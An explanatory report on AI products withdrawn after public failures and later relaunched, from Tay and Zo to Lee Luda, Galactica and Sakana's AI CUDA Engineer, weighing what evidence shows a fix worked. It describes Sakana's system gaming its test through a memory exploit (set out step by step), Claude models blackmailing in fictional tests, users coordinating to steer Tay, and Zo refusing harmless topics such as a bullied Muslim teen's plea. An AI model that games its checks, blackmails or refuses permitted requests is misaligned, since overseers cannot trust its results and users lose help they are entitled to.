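# Withdrawn and relaunched AI products: did the fixes work?

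## What counts as a withdrawal, a relaunch and a fix

Companies sometimes withdraw an AI product after it misbehaves in public, then relaunch it and say they have fixed it. The evidence behind that claim varies widely. Before the South Korean company Scatter Lab relaunched its chatbot Lee Luda (Iruda in Korean) in October 2022, it checked a random sample of the new version's replies and found 99.56% of them safe, according to Lee's *Controversial AI 'Iruda' on Discriminatory Remarks... Returns After Receiving Better Training*. Microsoft gave no figure when it followed its failed chatbot Tay with a similar one, Zo, in late 2016. According to CBS News, it wrote that Zo had "strong checks and balances in place to protect her from exploitation".

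### Withdrawal and relaunch

A withdrawal happens when a company takes a product, feature or model version out of use because of how it behaved, whether the company decides this itself or a regulator orders it. An outage does not count, because the product stops for technical reasons unrelated to its behaviour. Nor does an ordinary retirement, in which a company replaces an old model with a newer one.

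European law defines "withdrawal" more narrowly. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 3*, a "withdrawal" keeps a system that is still in the supply chain from reaching the market, while a "recall" returns a system to its provider, takes it out of service or disables it. Under these definitions, switching off a chatbot that people already use looks more like a recall. The wider sense is more convenient here because a company that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off for everybody at once. The legal distinction matters for physical goods, because a toy maker can stop selling a talking toy while those already sold keep working.

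Many withdrawals are partial, because most AI products have several surfaces. A surface is a route to the model, such as a website, an app, a social network account or the developer interface that other firms use to build the model into their own products. A company can close one surface and leave the rest open, so a description of a withdrawal should specify which surfaces were closed.

A relaunch is the return of the same product or feature, or of a named successor that does the same job. Successors are included because companies often drop a damaged name. VentureBeat noted when Zo appeared that Tay had never come back on any platform. Zo still counts as Tay's relaunch because Microsoft offered it for the same purpose, casual conversation with the public.

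### Five kinds of fix

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether islanders make good neighbours, and it replies that islanders are thieves. A screenshot spreads, and the company withdraws the chatbot. Suppose also that the cause is the model's training text, which contains many pages that connect islanders with theft. The company can choose from five kinds of fix, and any of them could stop the chatbot from giving the same reply to the same question.

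*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) proposes a procedure for handling incidents with advanced AI models. It separates containment, which limits the spread of harm, from remediation, which repairs the underlying cause. When a company announces a "fix", it can mean either.

**Rollback** replaces the faulty version with an earlier one. It is quick, and it removes the fault if the latest update introduced it. But perhaps the earlier version learned from the same text about islanders, and the update only made the chatbot blunter. Unless the company finds out what in the update led the chatbot to voice the insult, a later update may have the same effect.

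**Retraining** changes the model itself, through further training or new data. Of the five, only retraining can correct the cause in this example, though it often does not. The company might train the model on a thousand courteous answers to questions about islanders as neighbours. The chatbot might then answer those questions courteously but still make the burglar an islander when someone asks for a crime story.

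*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem with a different fault. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic wanted to stop its Claude models from acts such as blackmail in fictional dilemmas. They first trained a model on about 10,000 transcripts that closely resembled the test and showed good conduct, but the rate of bad conduct fell only from 22% to 15%. Transcripts in which the model also explained its ethical reasons reduced it to about 3%. Yet training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits, and the researchers judged it likely to "narrowly fix the symptom". A much smaller set of conversations, in which a user faces a dilemma and the model gives advice, matched the best result on the original test and also improved results on a broader assessment. Retraining can therefore fix more than the reported example,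 but a test that resembles the training data cannot show whether it has.

Hofmann and colleagues, in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), compared the stereotypes that language models openly express about African Americans with those they attach to African American dialect when race isn't mentioned. Training on human feedback made the open stereotypes of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 much more favourable but did not visibly change the hidden ones. A survey of such training methods, *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), describes an experiment on a small model, GPT-2 medium, which suggested that training against toxic language had bypassed the model's ability to produce it rather than removed it.

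**A new system prompt** changes the standing instructions that the company gives the model before the user's first message, but not the model itself. The company might add "Never make negative generalisations about islanders." This takes minutes and can work well. In April 2025, after an update made ChatGPT flatter its users, OpenAI changed the system prompt late on a Sunday night and began a full rollback the next day, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The developer Simon Willison published a comparison of the prompts before and after; the old one had told the model to adapt to the user's tone and preference. In the islander example, the model keeps its negative association with islanders, and a long conversation or a cleverly worded request may get round the instruction. Other firms that use the developer interface write their own system prompts, which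 may not include the new sentence.

**A filter** is a separate check that blocks some inputs or outputs, also without changing the model. It might block any reply containing both "islanders" and "thieves" but allow "I'd keep the shed locked if they moved in," which implies the same prejudice. Commercial filters are more sophisticated than a word list, but they can also miss replies like this. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately corrupted a model's training data and then scored its replies with Detoxify, a widely used toxicity detector. Detoxify mostly measured offensive wording, and it gave low scores to some replies in which a second model, asked to look for stereotypes, found the speakers described as lazy or as thugs.

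**A restriction** removes a capability, a topic or a group of users, so the failure has fewer chances to occur. The chatbot might decline to discuss any ethnic or regional group, or the company might close it to children. VentureBeat reported that Zo refused to talk about politics. O'Brien, Ee and Williams list many more restrictions, including caps on the number of prompts, shorter sessions and bans on high-stakes uses. A restriction can be the most honest of the five if the company says plainly that it has removed something. But it doesn't change what the model has learned about islanders, which could still affect its answer when a user writes that his neighbour grew up on the island and asks whether to lend him a drill.

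In practice, companies combine several kinds of fix. After the flattery episode, OpenAI's announcement *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* listed a rollback, changes to training, new system prompts and more guardrails. Combining fixes is sensible engineering, but outsiders then find it hard to tell which change was responsible for any improvement, or what would happen if the company later dropped one.

All five can also lead to over-correction, where the fix makes the product refuse or distort harmless requests. If the filter blocks every mention of islanders, it removes the insult but also stops the product from answering an islander who wants a recipe from home. The fix would still get a perfect score on a test that counts only insults.

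### What a company can offer as evidence

The kinds of evidence that a fix worked differ mainly in how easily an outsider could show that the company is wrong. The table lists them from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|
| A promise | Wait for the next failure |
| A description of the changes | Judge whether they could plausibly reach the cause |
| An internal test without figures | Note that the company says it tested |
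| An internal test with figures | Compare the result with a target and, if the company publishes them, with the baseline and the test questions |
| An independent retest | Read findings from someone the company neither employs nor directs |
| Continued reporting after the return | See whether the failure rate stays down as users and the model change |

The baseline in the fourth row is the failure rate before the fix. Without a baseline, a good score after the relaunch may only mean that the test was easy.

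Real announcements often fall between two rows of the table. FoloToy, the maker of an AI teddy bear called Kumma, paused sales after a review of AI toys found problems. Its statement on the return lists an internal audit, stronger content moderation and new safety rules, and mentions "rigorous review, testing, and reinforcement" but gives no results. The statement therefore combines a description of changes with an internal test reported without figures. FoloToy's later article, *Building AI Toys for Families*, offers stronger evidence. It reports that the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, the consumer group that had warned about the toy, tested the bear again and called it "better behaved". This is an independent retest, though a toy can be better than it was and still not good enough for a child.

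The order is a rule of thumb, because quality varies within each kind of evidence. A company that publishes a thousand test questions with its results gives the public more evidence than a journalist who tries five prompts in an afternoon. Internal tests can also mislead the company that runs them. OpenAI's tests of the flattering update generally looked good before the launch because none of them measured flattery.

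The last kind seems to be the hardest to get. Scatter Lab said that it would keep monitoring certain keywords after Luda's return. This is worth doing, but it remains a promise until the company publishes what it finds. The AI Act defines "post-market monitoring" as collecting and reviewing experience from use to spot any need for correction. The definition itself does not require the provider to publish the results.

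### Why a language model is hard to certify as repaired

When ordinary software fails, an engineer can often find the faulty lines, change them, and rerun the input that caused the failure. This is called a regression test. If the program now gives the right output, it will usually keep doing so, and for many bugs that is enough to confirm the fix. The same test would show very little about whether a fix worked in the case of the chatbot and the islanders.

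One reason is chance. A language model picks each word at random from a weighted list of candidates, so the same question can get a polite answer nine times and an insult the tenth. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) put 876 harmful requests to four openly available models, twenty times each, varying the random seed and the "temperature", which controls how random the word choice is. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got different decisions on different runs, such as a refusal on one and partial help on another. Even at a temperature of zero, which should remove the chance, decisions varied for 5% to 12% of the requests. Larsen attributes this to small differences in the chips' arithmetic and errors by the model that graded the answers. For one of the four models, a single run agreed with the verdict of all twenty only 92.5% of the time.

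These were small models, and the rates may well differ for a large commercial chatbot, but the pattern is probably more general. Decisions varied most where it is unclear what is acceptable, as with requests for copyrighted text, and hardly at all on the few requests about self-harm. Some insults to a group, such as slurs, are easy to judge, while others, such as jokes about islanders, are harder. One clean rerun of the famous prompt is therefore weak evidence of a fix, and the number of runs needed depends on sampling error.

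The range of inputs is a bigger problem. Nobody can list all the ways a conversation might turn to islanders, so a test needs held-out questions, which the people who made the fix have not seen. Even those may not differ enough from the original. In *Redirected, Not Removed*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested seven models for the same stereotypes with seven kinds of task. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini refused 22.9% of the time when asked which of two groups should receive authority or resources, but only 1.6% of the time when asked to complete a sentence about the same groups. In fill-in-the-blank tasks about caste, the models refused 8.7% of the prompts that paired a caste with a bad trait and 1.0% of those that paired one with a good trait. Similarly, a chatbot that has learned not to call islanders thieves may still never choose an islander to fill the blank in "The ___ family next door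 was honest."

Kumar and colleagues conclude that safety training hides bias on questions that look like bias tests and leaves it in place elsewhere, but their results don't fully fit that pattern. When GPT-5.4-mini did answer the direct questions, it chose the stereotyped option every time, while its completed sentences were much closer to neutral. The audit does show that results on one kind of question are a poor guide to results on another, which makes a relaunch harder to judge.

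A test covers one version of the model with one set of instructions and filters, and companies change all of these after launch. OpenAI released five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, in about a year. FoloToy sends out its safety rules through the cloud, so a bear that passed a test one week may run under different rules the next. *Evaluation blind spots and eliciting moving targets* (2025), an essay on a Columbia University statistics blog, compares this to whack-a-mole, because each new kind of feedback in training means searching the entire model again for new faults. The AI Act defines a "substantial modification" as a change that the provider's original assessment did not foresee and that either affects the system's compliance with the rules for high-risk systems or alters its intended purpose. Rewording a chatbot's system prompt would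 often not meet that definition.

It is still possible to know whether a product has been repaired, but only in a narrower sense of "repaired". A company can reasonably claim that the failure rate fell from one figure to another by a certain date, for a stated range of requests on a named version and interface, but it can hardly claim that the chatbot will never fail in the same way again.

### The choice of cases

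The cases run from Tay in 2016 to the chatbot Grok, and include an image generator, research tools, a screen-recording feature and a teddy bear. In each case, the public could see the failure, the company withdrew at least a feature or a version, and there is enough published material to follow what the company did next. The cases are informative for these reasons, but they are not a random sample of failed AI products.

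Publicity most obviously affects which failures get recorded. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists 11 reports under its entry for Luda's offensive remarks, on its *Scatter Lab* page. Failures that nobody reports leave no such record. Platformer's *These founders realized their bot was unsafe — and actually shut it down* describes a chatbot that Luke Whiting and a friend built, then closed because they concluded it was unsafe. Few people would have heard of it if Whiting hadn't told a journalist.

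Relying on famous cases could make fixes look either more or less successful than they usually are. A second failure gets more press coverage than a repair that works, so relaunches may look worse than they are. But a company under heavy press scrutiny has more reason than most to repair its product properly.

The cases are also biased towards products that were easy to withdraw. O'Brien, Ee and Williams point out that Microsoft pulled Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled Galactica, a model for scientific text, after three days, before many other products had come to depend on them. They worry that companies will hesitate longer to withdraw a model that is built into hundreds of other firms' services. Companies may quietly patch failures in those models without withdrawing them, and such failures would be missing from any list of relaunches. The cases can show how fixes fail and what evidence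 companies offer for them, but not what share of all relaunched AI products were fixed.

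## Tay and Lee Luda: two chatbots pulled for hate speech

Microsoft launched its chatbot Tay in the United States on 23 March 2016. Tay imitated a young woman and was meant to improve its small talk by learning from the people who wrote to it on Twitter, Snapchat, GroupMe and Kik. Within a day it was denying the Holocaust, abusing women and praising Hitler, and Microsoft took it offline.

### How users steered Tay

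Users could largely control what Tay said. Its "repeat after me" function let anyone dictate a tweet. It also learned from conversations immediately, so an insult from one user could end up in a reply to another. BuzzFeed News reported that people on the message boards 4chan and 8chan coordinated to make it repeat racist views.

Microsoft seems to have given Tay some protection against offensive output, although other developers of Twitter bots could hardly believe that the company had apparently launched it without a blacklist of words it must not use. Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)* cites an Ars Technica report that Tay gave safe, canned answers about certain subjects, such as Eric Garner, whom New York police killed in 2014. Microsoft had evidently expected trouble on some topics, but not an organised effort to teach the bot abuse. *Navigating Gendered Anthropomorphism in AI Ethics* quotes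 the apology by Peter Lee, a Microsoft vice president, who took "full responsibility for not seeing this possibility ahead of time".

Tay briefly came back online by accident on 30 March. Meyer (2016), in *Microsoft’s Tay ‘AI’ Bot Returns, Disastrously*, described it tweeting "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second, to itself and to other accounts, filling the feeds of more than 200,000 followers. Microsoft then made the account private. According to NDTV's *Microsoft's AI Chatbot Tay Messes Up Again on Twitter*, the company said it had "inadvertently activated" Tay during testing. Apart from a tweet about smoking drugs in front of the police, the content was mostly harmless, and the main fault was the tweeting loop. A regression test built from the previous week's racist prompts would probably have missed it.

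### Zo and the blocking of topics

Microsoft released Tay's successor, Zo, more cautiously in December 2016. Zo was available on only one messaging app (Fortune, 2016), and people had to sign up for an invitation, according to ITPro's *Microsoft reveals Zo chatbot as follow-up to Tay*. eWeek's *Microsoft Gives Social AI Chatbots Another Try With Zo* reported that an early user found Zo harder than Tay to trick into objectionable remarks. BuzzFeed News later wrote that Zo had the same underlying technology as Tay, though Microsoft called Zo's technology more evolved.

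The most visible change was that Zo avoided whole topics. *Let's Talk About Race* (Schlesinger, O'Hara and Taylor, 2018; O'Hara worked at Microsoft Research) describes the usual method, a blacklist. A developer lists forbidden strings of letters, and if a message contains one, even inside a longer word, the program discards the message or sends a stock reply. Kazemi, who developed a publicly available blacklist for Twitter bots, was willing to block "homogenous" and "Pakistan", which both begin with letters that form a slur, in order to miss fewer insults. But Schlesinger and colleagues point out that a bot that cannot mention Pakistan makes a whole country invisible.

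Microsoft described Zo's controls only loosely, as a mixture of machine learning, "semantic models, rules and real-time human injection", but from the outside they behaved much like a blacklist. The most thorough press test is Quartz's *Microsoft’s politically correct chatbot is even worse than its racist one*, based on occasional chats with Zo over more than a year, up to July 2018. When told "I get bullied sometimes", Zo replied sympathetically and asked what had happened. When told "I get bullied sometimes for being Muslim", it replied that it had no interest in chatting about religion. It dismissed a remark that a song had "played at my bar mitzvah" but chatted cheerfully about going to church on Sunday. If the user kept returning to a blocked subject, Zo ended the conversation.

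The two messages about bullying differ only in the mention of being Muslim, so that mention almost certainly caused the different replies. A Muslim teenager looking for comfort was therefore much more likely to set off the block than a Christian one, although Microsoft presumably introduced it to stop the bot from insulting minorities. The Quartz article is an opinion piece and does not count how often this happened. But the writer got the same kind of response to these topics throughout the year, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

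After Quartz asked Microsoft about the problem, Zo reacted somewhat more mildly to a few terms. When a user mentioned "Jews" or "Arabs", it would try to change the subject before leaving the conversation. Microsoft declined to explain why "bar mitzvah" triggered a refusal.

The block also let offensive remarks through. In July 2017, Zo called the Quran "very violent" in its fourth message to a BuzzFeed News reporter. In a longer excerpt published by Neowin, the reporter typed the name of the politician Sarah Palin, and Zo replied that it did not discuss politics. The reporter then asked what it thought about healthcare, and Zo made the remark about the Quran. The controls had caught a politician's name in the user's message but missed a hostile generalisation about a religion in Zo's own reply. Microsoft told BuzzFeed News that such replies were rare and that it had taken action to eliminate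 them, but it gave no failure rate from before or after that action.

In a third kind of failure, the chatbot's reply contained no offensive word. In September 2017, Schlesinger and colleagues chatted with Zo about A Tribe Called Red, a Canadian group that blends hip-hop with First Nations music. They asked Zo to look the group up and tell them what it thought, and it answered "Choctaw", the name of an Indigenous people from the southeastern United States. The researchers suggest that Zo had linked the band's name to Indigenous peoples and produced the name of one. They found the answer disrespectful because it treated thousands of distinct nations as interchangeable. No reasonable blacklist would include "Choctaw". The researchers recommend training chatbots on a wide range of respectful conversations about race, which would mean retraining rather than filtering.

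Even so, Zo did not collapse as Tay had. It was still running in July 2018, nineteen months after its launch. By then it had expanded to Messenger, Skype, Twitter and GroupMe, and Microsoft reported more than 100 million conversations. It is unclear how much the topic block helped. Microsoft told BuzzFeed News that it had seen no coordinated attempt to corrupt Zo, so Zo may never have faced the kind of attack that brought down Tay.

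Pandorabots, a company that hosts chatbots, had found a more direct way to address the cause of Tay's failure. Its bots could remember details within one conversation, but a human supervisor had to approve anything a bot would retain for all users. Such a safeguard would not require a bot to refuse to discuss a bar mitzvah. Pandorabots' chief executive, Lauren Kunze, told Quartz that people on 4chan had tried several times to corrupt its chatbot Mitsuku and had failed, though this is the company's account of its own product.

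### Lee Luda's first three weeks

Scatter Lab released Lee Luda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old female student, on Facebook Messenger on 23 December 2020. *Controversial chatbot leaves lessons on AI use ethics* reports that the chatbot attracted more than 750,000 users in three weeks, over 80% of them teenagers. A week after the launch, users of a male-dominated forum were sharing ways to draw it into sexual conversations.

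Luda then made offensive remarks about minorities, several of which Buaeri lists in *AI 'Iruda' Service Temporarily Suspended*. Asked about lesbians, Luda answered "disgusting" and "creepy". It said that Black people "look creepy", and when a user asked what it would do if someone were disabled, it replied that they would have to die. Much of the blame for Tay fell on users who had taught it abuse. Some users manipulated Luda as well, but it could also give these answers to a plain question about a minority.

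Scatter Lab's chief executive, Kim Jong-youn, told Chae (2021), in *Lee Lu-da 2.0*, that about 2,000 people had tested Luda over six months before the launch, and that the company had banned biased and violent words it found in their conversations. Kim conceded that this was "insufficient", since 820,000 people later talked to Luda and found many more ways to get a discriminatory reply. The list of banned words was probably a problem too, because it would hardly catch a phrase like "they look creepy".

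The company at first defended the product, saying that Luda needed more training and would stabilise over time. On 11 January 2021 it apologised and announced that it would suspend Luda. It said it had already dealt with the known cases and was adding newly discovered expressions to the filter, the same method that had just failed.

### The private messages

By then a separate scandal had broken out over the messages Scatter Lab had used to build Luda. They came from Science of Love, another Scatter Lab app, which estimated how fond two people were of each other from their messages on KakaoTalk, South Korea's dominant messaging service.

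The Personal Information Protection Commission, the country's privacy regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January and ruled on 28 April. Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea* reports the regulator's findings that Scatter Lab trained the model on about 9.4 billion messages from some 600,000 people, and that it also stored about 100 million messages by women in their twenties, from which Luda chose its replies. So when Luda said something hateful, it was probably repeating a sentence that a real person had sent in private. The same design could expose somebody's personal details to a stranger.

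Scatter Lab and the commission disagreed about how well the company had protected those details. When it suspended Luda, the company said it had removed names, email addresses and all numbers. Kim later told Chae that 19 of about 20 controversial screenshots were manipulated or blurred. The commission found that Scatter Lab had trained the model without deleting or encrypting names, phone numbers and addresses. It also found that the company had posted 1,431 messages on the code-sharing site GitHub that still contained 22 first names and 34 locations. The commission did not consider a line about "new service development" in the apps' terms to be consent.

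The commission found eight violations of the privacy law, including collecting data from children under 14 without a guardian's consent. Jo's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'* reports that the commission imposed a total penalty of 103.3 million won, about $93,000, and ordered the developer to correct the violations. The commission did not rule on the chatbot's remarks about lesbians or disabled people, so it had no reason to check later whether the remarks had stopped.

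Scatter Lab had already announced on 15 January that it would discard Luda's entire database and conversation model as soon as the investigations ended, according to Koo's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded*. By August the company said it had erased the data. This went much further than the change from Tay to Zo, because the old replies could not resurface if the company no longer had them.

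### How Scatter Lab built version 2.0

The new version still learned from Science of Love conversations. Kim told Chae that the company had rewritten the app's terms, was asking its users for consent again, and removed identifying details under a process that outside experts regularly evaluated. Oh points out that of the two people in a conversation, only the one who uploaded it to the app had agreed to anything. As Kim described it, the new consent also came from the app's users, so it would not have covered the people they were writing to.

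The larger change was that version 2.0 used a generative model, Luda Gen1, which composes each sentence instead of picking one from storage. Kim gave the example that the model might learn from "I'm still doing this" and say "I'm working hard". The change removed the most direct way private messages had reached strangers, although generative models sometimes reproduce passages from their training text.

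It does less to prevent prejudice, because a model trained on conversations that show contempt for a group can reproduce that contempt in new words. To address this, Scatter Lab wrote a guideline based on government guidance and research on AI ethics, and had three people judge whether each item of data was discriminatory. Kim admitted that such judgments are "very subjective and ambiguous" and often depend on context.

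Scatter Lab also responded to the sexual harassment of the chatbot by adding a model to detect abusive messages and penalties for users who sent them. The company kept Luda's persona as a female student, which some critics thought had contributed to the harassment. The entrepreneur Lee Jae-woong had argued that the developers would have chosen a different age and gender if they had thought about how often young women face harassment. Kim rejected this criticism and said that women in their twenties and thirties had developed Luda.

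The company released the new version in stages. Cha reported in *Ministry of Science and ICT Holds 2nd Artificial Intelligence Ethics Policy Forum* that a pilot was running by June 2022, when Scatter Lab presented its improvements and a draft ethics checklist at a government forum. According to Cha in *The Homework Left by 'Iruda'*, an open beta was under way by late August, when Kim presented the final draft of the checklist at the next forum. A government research institute, academics, lawyers and civic groups helped write the checklist, so outsiders had a real part in setting the company's rules. Cha describes presentations and discussion at the forums, but no test of the chatbot itself.

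### What the 99.56% figure can show

Scatter Lab ran a final trial from 4 to 23 October 2022. It was a split test, which gives different groups of users different versions of a product. The company announced the 99.56% figure on 26 October, the day before the official release, and said its target had been 99%.

Scatter Lab deserves credit for setting a target and publishing a number. But Lee's article on the relaunch does not explain what counted as "safe", who judged the replies, how many they read, or whether anyone outside the company checked the result. Scatter Lab does not appear to have published these details, each of which could change what the figure means.

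The definition of "safe" matters most. It could mean only free of slurs, or it could also exclude sexual replies, personal details and bad advice to a distressed teenager. Raters using the narrow definition would pass many replies that fail the broad one. They may have used the same guideline as the people who judged the training data, but Lee does not report this.

A rate of 99.56% safe replies, after rounding, could mean one unsafe reply in 225 or 44 in 10,000. With the larger sample, the company could be confident that it had met its target of at most 1% unsafe replies. It could not be confident with the smaller one, because a chatbot that gave unsafe replies exactly 1% of the time would give no more than one in about a third of samples that size.

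Even a large random sample would have consisted mainly of conversations about dinner, work or the weather, because those are what most people discuss with a virtual friend. Luda's worst remarks in 2021 came when users asked about particular groups. If one message in a thousand mentioned such a group and half the replies to those messages were hateful, they would lower the overall safety score by only 0.05 percentage points. To learn whether it had fixed the original fault, Scatter Lab needed a separate failure rate for questions about lesbians, disabled people and Black people, preferably measured with questions it had not used to develop the chatbot.

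Lee reports no safety score for the previous model either, although Scatter Lab did compare the two models on usage. Weekly conversation per user rose by about 40%, for example, and the share of users with more than 300 conversations on the first day rose by 67%. The first Luda might also have scored well above 90% on a random sample, since most of its replies were presumably harmless. At 99.56%, a heavy user would still get an unsafe reply now and then.

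There is weak evidence that the relaunch went better. The AI Incident Database lists the 2020 Luda case as Scatter Lab's only incident and has none for version 2.0. But it also has no entry for the company's next product, which attracted critical press reports.

### Zeta

By 2024 Scatter Lab had moved from a single AI friend to Zeta, an app where users create characters and act out stories with them. Zeta does a different job from Luda, so it isn't a relaunch, but it gives some idea of whether the company's safety practice outlasted the product. Moon (2025) reported in *This is the AI chatbot captivating 1 million Korean teens* that Zeta had around 900,000 monthly users in August 2025, most of them probably under 20.

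In April 2025 a reporter tried Zeta for The Asia Business Daily's *High User Immersion on Scatter Lab's AI Platform 'Zeta'* and encountered frequent profanity. One character, a stalker, installed a hidden camera in a men's locker room. The reporter also typed profanity to a Naver Webtoon chatbot character, and it objected to the language. In September, Moon described a test in which a shy transfer student character was "easy to nudge" into erotic exchanges, though these never became explicit. A school bully character insulted the user with strong profanity.

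Neither newspaper measured a failure rate, and some of this content is intentional. The bully's creator wrote her to be abusive, and people who choose her presumably want that. Scatter Lab therefore could not simply apply Luda's standard to Zeta, because a reply that would be unsafe from a friendly student may be in character for a gang boss. It would need a new definition of "safe" for fiction that teenagers help to write, and would need to test Zeta against it.

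The company says some of its earlier practice carried over. Its lawyer, Ha Joo-young, told Moon that Scatter Lab had built new anonymisation processes and brought in outside experts after Luda. The company also says it uses AI to detect abuse, bans users under 14 and applies a content standard similar to a film rating of 15 and over. But no third party reviews the content, and neither newspaper reports a safety figure like the one for Luda. Ha said that the filters were not perfect and that no system could be flawless with 2.3 billion conversations a month. That is true, and such a volume makes a published rate more useful. If each conversation counted as one reply, Luda's 0.44% would amount to about ten million unsafe replies a month.

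The way Scatter Lab trains Zeta may also work against its filters. The app often shows users two replies and asks them to pick one, and the company uses their choices to retrain the model. Its product lead, Jung Ji-su, told Moon that what matters is whether a reply "feels emotionally engaging". If teenagers tend to pick the more provocative reply, the model will learn to write more provocatively unless another part of the training counteracts this.

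Lee Sun-goo, who teaches science and technology policy at Yonsei University, told Moon that the authorities could punish Scatter Lab over Luda because the company had misused personal data. Lee said South Korea has no comparable legal framework for sexualised role-play or for teenagers' attachment to an AI companion.

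## Galactica and the AI CUDA Engineer: research tools that produced false results

Mistakes by research tools are harder to notice than the obvious problems with Tay's tweets or Luda's remark about disabled people, because a false result can look just like a true one. Meta's Galactica wrote fluent articles with invented references. Sakana AI's AI CUDA Engineer wrote code that seemed extremely fast, partly because it exploited faults in the program that tested it. Meta closed Galactica's public demo, while Sakana corrected its test and published lower figures.

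### Galactica

Meta released Galactica, a language model for science, in November 2022. Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) report in *Galactica* that they trained it on 106 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), 83% of them from 48 million scientific papers. The rest came mostly from code and reference works. The researchers chose this material because models trained on unselected web text may repeat its misinformation.

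Taylor and colleagues reported strong benchmark results. On a test of recalling equations, Galactica scored 68.2%, against 49.0% for the latest GPT-3. On mathematics problems, it scored 20.4%, against 8.8% for PaLM, a Google model more than four times its size. They hoped that such models would write literature reviews and encyclopedia articles, and would become the next way people access scientific knowledge. But neither score measures how often a whole article by Galactica would be true.

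Galactica learned to predict, from the surrounding text, which paper an author would cite. Taylor and colleagues found that it predicted citations better than search-based methods did. Presumably each passage in that test had a real reference. But a user of the demo could ask for an article on anything, including subjects with no suitable paper, and the model could still produce a plausible reference. The researchers knew that a model working from memory may blend facts together. They saw a "strong case" for letting models look up documents, but left that to future research.

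Users found the problem within days. Vice reported that Galactica credited real authors with papers that don't exist and filtered out entire categories of research. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, said that in all the cases he tried "it was wrong or biased but sounded right and authoritative". These examples don't show how often Galactica invented something.

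On 17 November, about three days after the launch, the team announced that it had "paused the demo for now", according to *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022). The demo does not appear to have returned, but The Conversation noted that the model's code was still available to anyone. Almost two years later, *SciDFM* (2024) used two sizes of Galactica as comparison models.

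This was a defensible choice, since a researcher who downloads a model to study it is less likely than a student to mistake an invented article for fact. But Meta left the model unchanged and did not claim to have fixed it, so outsiders had no fix to test.

### The AI CUDA Engineer

On 20 February 2025, the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that uses language models to write kernels, the small programs that carry out calculations on a graphics chip. CUDA is Nvidia's platform for programming its chips. Faster kernels make AI models cheaper to train and run. Clark (2025) reported in *Import AI 401* that Sakana said its kernels ran as much as 10 to 100 times faster than the same operations in PyTorch, a widely used AI programming library.

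*The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system worked. It took its tasks from KernelBench, a public set of 250 operations written in PyTorch. Language models proposed four kernels at a time. A test program checked whether each kernel's output matched PyTorch's within a small tolerance, then measured how long the kernel took. A kernel that needed half of PyTorch's time had a speedup of 2x. The system then showed the models up to five correct kernels, from slowest to fastest, and asked for better ones.

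Sakana later admitted that the system had found a "memory exploit" that let some kernels avoid the correctness check. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update to the benchmark, describes a common trick of this kind:

1. The test program runs the PyTorch version, which leaves the right answer in the chip's memory.
2. It runs the new kernel and reads the result from the same part of memory.
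3. The kernel has calculated nothing, so the right answer from PyTorch is still there.
4. The program finds a perfect match and passes the kernel.
5. The timer records almost no time, which gives an enormous speedup.

The search made this worse by favouring the fastest kernels that passed, so a kernel that did nothing could become the best example for the models to imitate.

A Twitter user, @main_horse, found the exploit by testing the kernels that Sakana had published. Sakana had missed it despite some warning. Halfacree reported in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) that the company had already thrown out early results in which the system reused answers from an earlier PyTorch run. Six days before the announcement, the research organisation METR had also published *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025), a study of the same benchmark.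 METR removed 43 tasks as unsuitable, by the Stanford lab's count. Sakana kept all 250 so that it could compare its results with the benchmark's own.

By 24 February, Sakana had admitted the fault, apologised and promised a revised paper. It also said the system could exploit weaknesses in the tasks themselves.

### What remained of the speedups

Sakana's chief executive, David Ha, said that the system had "cheated" and that the real gain would be closer to 10% to 100%, or 1.1x to 2x, according to Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*, which summarises a Nikkei Asia report. The amended version of the February paper gives a median speedup of 1.34x over all 250 tasks. The 1.52x in its abstract is the median for only the 186 tasks on which the kernel was at least as fast as PyTorch.

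The amended paper still claims speedups of 50x or more for a few operations, such as multiplying by a diagonal matrix. Sakana explained the problem with that example in September, in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which examined the benchmark's tasks. Multiplying by a diagonal matrix only requires scaling each row by one number, but the benchmark's PyTorch code did the calculation inefficiently. A kernel that only scaled the rows was 51 times faster. Its answer was correct, but a programmer could have gained much of that speed by rewriting the PyTorch code.

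Another task included a softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into shares adding up to 1. Each list in this task contained a single number, so the share was always 1. A generated kernel wrote in the 1 directly, for a speedup of almost 124x. It too gave the right answer, but only because the task needed almost no calculation.

Lange and colleagues excluded almost 90 of the 200 simpler tasks because their PyTorch code was slow, their outputs were close to zero, or their outputs barely changed with the input. Without these flawed tasks, the average speedup fell from 3.13x to 1.49x. Both figures come from a newer version of the system, so 1.49x is not a corrected figure for the February version.

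The same paper introduced a new benchmark, robust-kbench. It runs each kernel with several input sizes and several random starting states, and measures time in more than one way. It covers the calculations needed to train a model as well as those needed to run it. On these tasks the system's kernels were up to 2.5 times faster than PyTorch, though some lost speed on input sizes they had not been optimised for. Sakana published the benchmark's code, so outsiders can repeat the measurements.

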